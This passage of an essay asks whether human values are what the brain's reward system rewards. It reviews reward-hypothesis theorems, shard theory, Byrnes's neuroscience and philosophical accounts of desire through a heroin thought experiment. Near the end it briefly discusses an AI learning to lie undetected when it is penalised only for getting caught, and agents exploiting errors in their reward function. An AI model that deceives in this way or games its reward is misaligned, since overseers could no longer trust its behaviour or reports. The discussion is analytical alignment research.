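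Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi supposed that a group and each of its members have utility functions. If the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem does not determine the weights. If two drives each rank gambles consistently but have arbitrary units, we can't work out from their rankings alone how much a unit of one is worth in units of the other.

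Attitudes to risk can also be hard to express as a Markov reward. Someone may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists often explain this by assuming that each extra unit matters less, as it does if value is the square root of the total. The guaranteed reward is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward has totals that equal a curved function like this of another reward's totals in every possible course of events.

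For example, if the value of money to her is the square root of the amount in pounds, the first £100 adds 10 and the second adds only 4.1, so the reward for receiving £100 has to depend on how much she already has. If we ignore delay, a reward function that includes her bank balance can account for this difference. It would not explain the choices in Allais's puzzle, because those violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory whatever utility curve we use.

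Other goals concern what an agent could do. Two people spend a contented evening at home, but somebody has locked one of them in without his knowledge. They see and do the same things, but someone who values freedom will think that the person locked in has lost something. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that must always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. In a building we know well, we could penalize entering any room with no way back. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward can express this goal in all environments, because the rooms to penalize would change from one building to the next.

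Bowling and colleagues exclude some goals of this kind by assuming that two policies that lead to the same histories are equally good. This rules out a woman's goal of being someone who would shelter a refugee, if no refugee will ever come to her. Their basic result also requires the goal to depend only on what the agent observes and does, so it does not cover a mother who wants her daughter to be safe, and not just to believe that she is. They extend the result to cases where someone who observes more than the agent supplies the reward, but no one does this for a brain.

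Skalse and Abate titled a related paper *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, while Bowling and colleagues say they neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis. These positions are closer than they sound, because the answer depends on what counts as a goal. The hypothesis is true if goals have to meet the conditions, but false if any intelligible aim counts, since keeping average risk below a limit is then a counterexample.

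### Whether reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) goes further than Sutton, proposing that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In one example, an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

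We can specify a reward for pebbles before we see how the agent behaves, so this is more than the trivial claim about a reward for doing what the agent does anyway. But the evidence for the claim is often weaker than it looks. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), a critical reply, calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that Silver and colleagues rely on observed behaviour being consistent with reward maximisation. Almost any behaviour is consistent with some reward, so better evidence would be a simple reward, chosen in advance, that produced abilities nobody had built in.

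Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that intelligence may involve maximising reward, but argue that the reward should be a vector, which is a list of separate numbers. Silver and colleagues regard a single reward as the general case and methods for several objectives as a special case. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because an agent that can handle several rewards can also handle one. They add that a single number limits what an agent can pursue, since a weighted sum rules out some compromises, as it does for the hiker. An agent with separate rewards can also adapt faster when its needs change, and simulations with one learner per need support this.

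Their arguments from biology are less convincing. They point out that an animal must respond to pain at once but can put off responding to hunger for hours or days, and conclude that no single signal could combine the two. But a single reward function can give a large reward for escaping pain and a small one for eating, then increase the reward for eating as the animal gets hungrier. They also object that the exchange rates of any common currency in the brain would change with hunger and thirst, but a single reward function can take both as inputs.

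Their discussion of salt is more helpful. Even for this one nutrient, they list separate signals from taste, the process of eating and the concentration of the blood. A single reward function could still represent these signals if the brain combined them consistently, but only evidence about how it combines them could show whether it does.

Vamplew and colleagues also concede that a single measure of success can produce an agent with several goals. Natural selection favours reproduction, but animals mostly pursue food, water, company and sex, and need not represent reproduction as a goal. An artificial agent that maximises one reward might similarly develop several internal ones. If so, Silver and colleagues could be right about what is enough to produce intelligence even if they are wrong about how an intelligent agent works inside. Vamplew and colleagues point out that saying a squirrel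 maximises survival does not explain the mechanism that makes it behave like a squirrel.

The rest of their case is practical and concerns artificial agents. They argue that unrestricted pursuit of a single reward is dangerous, and compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment about a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They also think that designers will find it easier to state several objectives separately than to combine them into one number, and that people could then inspect and correct the trade-offs. These are good reasons to build agents with several rewards, but they are not evidence about how many rewards a person has.

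### Telling values from mistakes

The theorems about preferences assume that we already know how an agent ranks its options. Researchers have to infer a person's ranking from their behaviour, and people make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that we cannot distinguish an agent's values from its errors using behaviour alone, even if we favour simple explanations.

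The dieter's evening bun shows the difficulty. Suppose she does whichever of two things has the stronger pull, and that the bun's pull is its value to her plus the strength of her habit. Walking on has a value of 1 and no habit to add to it, so its pull is 1.

| Value of the bun | Strength of the habit | Pull of the bun | What we would say about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | She prefers the bun and acts on her preference |
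| 0 | 2 | 2 | She would rather walk on, but habit wins |
| −3 | 5 | 2 | She dislikes buns and has a very strong habit |

All three accounts predict that she will buy the bun, so more observations of the same kind would not distinguish them. The smallest payment she would accept to walk past would show that the bun's pull exceeds that of walking on by 1, but not how much of the pull is habit. The predictions would stay the same even if we reversed all her values and supposed that she always picks the worst option.

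The simplest account of a person's behaviour may be that she makes no mistakes and gets a reward for whatever she does. That account is hardly longer than a description of her behaviour. A believable account is longer, because it also has to describe her goals, habits and misjudgements, and how they combine. Preferring simpler accounts could therefore lead us to choose a reward function that predicts nothing.

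This lack of uniqueness goes well beyond the choice of units. In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, an agent's preferences determine its Markov reward except for its scale, but only if we know how the agent ranks every gamble between histories and that this ranking reflects its goals. An observer who sees only what the dieter buys knows neither. If her choices violate independence, he also can't tell whether she has a goal that no reward can represent or is pursuing an ordinary goal badly.

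Experiments can narrow the possibilities if we make further assumptions. When a rat keeps pressing a lever for a food that has made it ill, researchers usually conclude that the pressing is a habit, because they assume that the rat no longer values the food. But the rat could also have come to value pressing for its own sake. The disgusted faces it makes at the food don't rule this out, since they show only how it evaluates the taste. This explanation becomes less plausible if the rat stops pressing once the lever has delivered the food a few times, because a rat that valued pressing itself would have less reason to stop.

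Similar evidence could help us interpret the dieter's behaviour. If she turned towards the counter just as readily after eating three buns at lunch, habit would be a better explanation than appetite. If she said each morning that she hoped to walk past the bakery, and took a longer way home when she remembered, we could reasonably conclude that she would rather not buy the bun. But that conclusion assumes that what she says and plans in the morning is a better guide to her values than what she does in the evening.

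## Whether a person's values are what the brain's reward system rewards

Even if neuroscientists showed that a person's whole brain learns from one reward function, and worked out exactly what that function rewards, they might still not know what that person values. For example, a woman who has never taken heroin can know that she would find it highly rewarding and still not want it.

A person may refuse heroin because she expects it to bring less reward in the long run. Suppose an ordinary day brings her a reward of 2, while heroin would bring 10 a day for a month and then −3 a day for a year as she lost her health and her job. Over those 395 days, her total reward would be 300 − 1,095 = −795 with heroin and 790 without it. A learner that maximized only total reward would also refuse.

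To rule out this explanation, suppose a doctor offers her a safe lifetime supply that will never stop working. Every day would bring a reward of 10 instead of 2, so if she cared only about reward, she would accept. Many people would presumably still refuse, and theories of how reward relates to values differ on why.

### Whether planning reveals her values

In 2012 the AI safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser suggested that people might have a hidden utility function, a consistent set of numbers for how good each outcome is. It would belong to the planning system, and people's choices would not reveal it because habits and Pavlovian responses also influence those choices. He thought that on reflection he might accept the planning system's preferences as his values and reject the output of the habit and Pavlovian systems, which evolved because they need little computation. His suggestion was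 tentative because nobody knew whether the planning system has consistent preferences or how the three systems combine.

Muehlhauser hoped the idea might help with a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky was suspicious of the idea because it was so convenient. He warned that if we kept only the system with the tidy utility function, we might lose love and friendship because they had been in the other two systems.

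The proposal seems to suit the heroin case. The woman refuses after thinking about what heroin would do to her, while the cravings she would have after a few doses would come largely from habits and cues. But in the usual model, a planning system values each outcome by the reward it would bring now. Such a system would lead her to accept the doctor's offer, because it would correctly predict a reward of 10 a day. If her planning system leads her to refuse, it must value outcomes in some other way, and Muehlhauser did not explain how.

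Yudkowsky's worry is reasonable but hard to test. A planning system could value a friend's happiness, so love need not come only from the other systems. Yet much of what people do for friends, such as hugging someone who is crying, involves no planning. Most experiments that separate planning from habit use food, money or shocks, so we can't tell from them how much of friendship would remain if only planning counted.

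Natural selection also acted on the behaviour that all the systems produced together, so we have little reason to expect the planning system to contain sensible goals by itself. Suppose a person's planning system gives revenge a value of 5, but an innate fear of fighting subtracts 6, so she keeps the peace. If we counted only the planning system's values as hers, we would conclude that she really wants revenge.

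### One reward function behind every desire

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, traces all learned desires to one main reward function. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts with random connections and learns from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies goals and reward signals. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) places the cortex and striatum in the learning subsystem and the hypothalamus and brainstem in the steering subsystem.

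The brain's reward function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. It also includes dozens of other innate drives, according to Byrnes's essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. He thinks the social ones give rise to compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice. Love and friendship would then depend on the same reward function as hunger, so a planner that used this function would not leave them out.

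Byrnes accepts that the brain has several systems that learn from reward. He gives a special role to the one that handles trade-offs between different parts of life, such as how much pain is worth enduring for a given gain in social status. The separate teaching signal in the tail of the striatum is therefore compatible with his view.

People often feel that their considered desires and their urges come from fundamentally different sources. Byrnes thinks one reward function can produce both, because the brain rewards thoughts and plans as well as events. Going to the gym may be unpleasant, but the thought "I'll go to the gym so that I can get fit" includes the benefit, so it can be rewarding before the person leaves the house. He also proposes that people get a small reward whenever they imagine others approving of them, perhaps 10,000 times a day, though that number is a guess.

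For the woman in the example, the thought of accepting the doctor's offer might produce a reward of 3 from the pleasure she imagines and −8 from shame and her family's distress. The total is −5, so she refuses, although the drug itself would produce a reward of 10.

Byrnes's earlier essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains how her desire and the reward can remain so different. He imagines an agent that acts on its desires, and a simple-minded demon inside its head that edits them. When the agent gets something, the demon compares how much the agent desired it with the reward it brought, and moves the desire towards the reward. The agent cannot look up the reward for something it has never tried, so its desire for that thing may predict the reward badly.

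With a learning rate of 0.5, one dose would change the woman's desire for heroin from −5 to −5 + 0.5 × (10 + 5) = 2.5. Because she can foresee wanting heroin afterward, she has a reason to avoid even one dose. People don't object to every such change. Byrnes wouldn't mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children.

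He himself gives addictive drugs as an example of a learned value outweighing reward. Some people go further and change what a drug does to them. Someone with an alcohol problem may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

Byrnes also explains why people rarely come to care about reward alone. A child learns that eating sweets predicts reward, and much later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict it too. By then she already expects the reward, so there is no prediction error to make her desire the signals, which Byrnes compares to the conditioning effect called blocking. He thinks nearly everyone wants to feel good, other things being equal, but very few people want only that.

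His account may be too flexible. If any thought can bring reward, we can explain any refusal by supposing that the thought of accepting was unpleasant. The theory would make firmer predictions if it specified the circuits, but that is difficult because the genome cannot simply build in a reward for a friend's happiness. Each brain learns its own concept of a friend, so the genome cannot identify in advance which neurons will represent it. Byrnes proposes that crude innate detectors for faces, voices and touch train a predictor, which later responds to thoughts of people who are absent. In his 2025 essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he acknowledges that these hypotheses need much more experimental data, especially detailed maps of neural connections.

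### Values that reward has shaped

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope also think that reward shapes what people value, but they deny that people usually value reward itself. According to their shard theory, a value is an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile brings reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. This creates a "friendship shard", which influences her to spend time with the friend again when the friend is nearby, even if she has never thought about reward.

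Turner applied the argument to drugs in 2022. Some learning algorithms provably find the behaviour that earns the most reward. If people learned this way, they would eventually travel across the world to get the reward from cocaine. But the proofs rely on conditions that no real animal meets. An animal that tried every possible action even once would soon kill itself. If a person never takes heroin, its reward never strengthens anything in their brain. Their existing values also give them a reason to avoid it, because caring mainly about the drug would make them pursue those values less.

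Turner argues that training an agent to earn reward selects for caring about anything that reliably goes with reward, just as strongly as it selects for caring about reward itself. This is a reply to the common counterargument that such training must select for agents that want reward. If agents earn reward only by putting away rubbish, one that cares about tidiness will do as well in training as one that cares about reward. The two would behave differently only when someone offers reward without tidiness, as the doctor offers the woman reward without friends, food or achievement.

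Turner concedes that people care about reward to some extent. He thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure. This preference would be some evidence against the claim that they value pizza itself, although pleasure may not be the same as the reward that drives learning.

Turner's argument mainly concerns learners that strengthen successful actions without planning. A planner that accurately predicted reward and always chose the option with the most reward would still accept the doctor's offer. Byrnes's essay about the demon extends Turner's conclusion to planners whose desires come from experience, because these agents plan with their current desires, even when those desires predict reward badly.

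*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares shard theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context fits what researchers know about conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences that may make values less tied to particular contexts. The woman has probably never had an offer like the doctor's, but she can still refuse it on a general principle, such as not wanting a chemical to decide what she cares about. Turner and Pope can reply that the effects of reward generalise from one situation to another, but they would need to explain how a principle can apply in a situation so unlike any that brought her reward.

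### Learned concepts and rewarded representations

Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that human values are a particular kind of learned value. In his account, people form concepts that group together situations in which they received reward, and these concepts acquire a good or bad feeling. Some concepts keep their appeal even after they stop leading to the original reward. Feelings also spread between related ideas. For example, someone who fears snakes may start to avoid zoos, and later any occasion when a friend might suggest visiting one. Similarly, the concept "heroin user" could be very unpleasant to a woman who has never seen the drug.

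Sotala argues that choices alone are a poor guide to values. In one test, children pointed to a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and received the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five and so received two, even though they understood the rule. Someone who judged their values by these choices alone would wrongly conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

He conjectures that liking matters more than wanting, because wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion. This conjecture doesn't explain why the woman refuses the doctor's offer, since she would presumably like the heroin.

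Sotala's suggestions for AI lead to different choices depending on whether the AI consults a person's present values or her future ones. An AI that was unsure about a scenario could estimate how much reward she would get from living in it, and how much she would then come to value it. Both estimates would favour the heroin. As a safeguard, Sotala adds that the AI should also consider whether her existing values would approve of its plan. This gives the answer she would want, but only because her existing values overrule the predicted reward.

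He acknowledges that the account does not fully explain why people act against their considered desires. He also does not work out how the account would apply if the brain has several systems that learn from reward.

The philosophers Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly connect desire more directly to the reward system. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Schroeder observes that people tend to pursue what they desire, enjoy getting it, and learn from getting it. He takes the connection with learning to be fundamental and treats pursuit and pleasure as the usual effects of desire. On his view, a mother desires her daughter's happiness for its own sake if her brain treats the thought or perception of that happiness as a reward. The theory explains why a desire can persist in someone too depressed to act on it or enjoy its fulfilment.

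On this theory, the woman doesn't necessarily desire heroin. The drug acts chemically on her reward system, so it could cause a strong learning signal without her brain representing anything as a reward. The theory is less clear about what happens next. If a few doses led her brain to treat the idea of being on heroin as a reward, she would desire it, and she might desire it for its own sake as much as she desires her daughter's happiness.

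Aronowitz counts Schroeder's theory among those that identify values with quantities in a reinforcement learning system and argues that such theories are incomplete. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it wrong to mix meat and dairy, but she still plans lunch by asking herself which of the two to have. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because part of her old way of valuing remains in how she divides up the possibilities.

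The woman may refuse heroin most evenings in a similar way. She considers whether to stay in or go out, and heroin never occurs to her. She never evaluates it, so her low desire for it does not explain the refusal. Two people could therefore have the same reward function and learned values but behave differently because only one of them thinks of heroin when planning an evening.

A defender of the reward theory could reply that these divisions merely reflect values stored elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for a simple artificial agent whose designer starts with a reward, such as escaping a maze, and then chooses the most useful way to represent the maze. But people's divisions also come from language, culture and their own past. For example, French speakers watching a video are more likely than German speakers to judge that a new event has begun when someone changes direction, which matches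 a difference in how the two languages describe movement.

This is good evidence that the ways people divide up their options don't all come from their current rewards, but it doesn't show that these divisions are values. French speakers presumably don't care more about corners. Aronowitz's better argument concerns Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but picks up his bird-loving brother's way of planning. She thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, whereas the reward theory implies that he was mistaken to adopt his brother's way of dividing up the options at all. She isn't sure others will share her intuition.

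### Whether a life full of reward would be good

AI researchers have a practical reason to ask what a person's values are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says that alignment research often equates human values with preferences, sometimes implicitly, and lists changing preferences among the difficulties with this approach. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021) considers whether an AI should instead learn a person's reward function, meaning her innate disposition to treat some stimuli as good or bad when she learns what to value. Food and some social contact are rewards in this sense, but ice cream, books and particular friends are not, because she has to learn to value them.

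Butlin tests any such target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. Many philosophers think a life of simulated experience would not be good for that person, however pleasant. Robert Nozick made this point in 1974 with his "Experience Machine" thought experiment. A target that gives a high score to life in the machine, or to direct brain stimulation, is therefore suspect.

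Butlin sees several reasons for optimism. The reward function is fundamental, because a person's other values depend on it and on the circumstances in which she happened to learn. If getting plenty of social reward requires real relationships, a high-reward life would include friends and family as well as enough food and little suffering. It may also include knowledge and achievement, since psychologists argue that people are naturally motivated to learn, explore and play. Some researchers explain this motivation by proposing that progress in learning is itself a reward.

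Simulations that Sotala describes suggest how such a reward could evolve. The simulated agents could do nothing to improve their evolutionary fitness in the first half of their lives. The reward function that gave them the highest fitness overall rewarded them early on for learning simple skills they would need later. Childhood play might be rewarding for the same reason.

These arguments work better for ordinary lives than for lives designed to produce a lot of reward. If the brain rewards progress in learning, an endless supply of well-chosen puzzles might bring as much reward as training to be a doctor. Butlin's assumption about relationships is also doubtful if Byrnes is right that people get reward from believing that a friend is happy, since a convincing fake friend could produce the same belief.

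One of Butlin's own three doubts concerns the boundary between the agent and its environment. Because animals have to generate their own reward signals, Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, treats the learner as a small agent inside the mind. On that view, the rest of the woman's brain is part of the learner's environment, and the doctor's heroin would give her a high-reward life. Her reward function might instead assign values to events in the outside world, such as meals and conversations, in which case heroin only produces the signal those events normally cause, without the events themselves. The error formula doesn't distinguish between these views, because r is 10 in both.

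Butlin also doubts that we know how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same, a very pleasant life on heroin is highly rewarding by definition. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among several. Experiments that separate wanting, liking and learning make it less likely that pleasure and reward are identical.

Finally, he questions whether people have a unique reward function. If the brain's learning systems use different ones, an AI would have to decide how to combine them. If reinforcement learning is a poor model of how people value things, there might be no reward function for an AI to learn. This doubt matters less for the woman's case than the doubt about boundaries, because even a single, perfectly known reward function could favour the doctor's offer.

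### Rewards for artificial agents

Byrnes's recent work also concerns AI. He asks what reward function would lead an AI to develop good motives of its own, as social instincts help people to do, and doesn't propose that an AI should maximise people's reward. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he writes that nobody has a good solution and that researchers think too narrowly about what reward functions can look like.

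Almost all reward functions that researchers use respond only to what an agent does and what happens as a result. Suppose an AI loses 10 points whenever someone catches it lying. It loses nothing for a lie that nobody notices, so it may learn to avoid getting caught. Byrnes argues that human social rewards also respond to what a person is thinking. A man who betrays his friend knows that the friend will suffer, and that thought is unpleasant even if he never gets caught. To copy this, engineers would need a reward that depends on what happens inside the AI.

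They would also have to decide how closely the agent's desires should match its reward. An agent that keeps learning may exploit errors in the reward function, much as the woman would if she accepted the heroin. If it stops learning too early, its desires will depend heavily on its early experiences and may not extend sensibly to new situations. Byrnes suggests that the brain deals with part of this problem by updating its model of other people only when they are present, so people can keep caring about absent friends even when they could get away with betraying them. He doesn't claim to have a general solution.

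Byrnes remained pessimistic in 2026. On 18 February he published a post titled *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). In another essay, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he explores how an AI might use something like human social instincts, but warns that his new ideas badly need scrutiny. Engineers who wanted to copy the human instincts would also have to rely on hypotheses about the brain that neuroscientists have not yet tested properly.

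### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of these disagreements are about the brain. Muehlhauser's hidden utility function requires the planning system to have a consistent set of values that habits and innate responses obscure. On Byrnes's view, planning draws on desires that the demon has edited piecemeal, so a person may want something when she thinks about it one way but not another. Researchers could look for evidence by checking whether people's preferences become consistent when they understand their options well and have time to plan.

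Byrnes also disagrees with Turner and Pope about how much the genome specifies. He thinks it builds fairly elaborate circuits for social drives, while they think people acquire these drives mostly through a general learning process, with some innate nudges towards things like friendship. Byrnes's view would gain support if researchers found cells in an animal's hypothalamus that made company rewarding, and switching them off early in life prevented the animal from forming social bonds but left its other learning intact.

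Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts about the woman. Suppose all sides agree that heroin would bring her a reward of 10, that her present desire for it is −5, and that one dose would raise the desire to 2.5. They could still give different answers when asked whether she values heroin:

| What "value" refers to | Closest position | Does she value heroin now? |
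|---|---|---|
| What her innate reward function rewards | The target that Butlin assesses | Yes, if the drug's direct effect on her brain counts |
| What she has learned to want | Byrnes; Turner and Pope | No |
| Concepts she has learned to feel good about | Sotala | No |
| What her brain represents as a reward | Schroeder and Arpaly | No |
| What she wants, together with how she divides up her options | Aronowitz | No, unless her way of planning favours it |

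People who answer yes and people who answer no expect her to make the same choice and agree about what heroin would do to her. They could end much of the argument by calling the 10 "reward" and the −5 "desire".

The choice of definition matters more when someone else has to decide for her. Suppose she is unconscious, and the doctor asks her brother whether to start giving her heroin. If he agrees, she will wake up wanting it and thank him, but if he refuses, she will wake up relieved. He can use her reward function to work out which life would bring her more reward, but he still has to decide whether the desires she has now should count for more than the ones heroin would give her.
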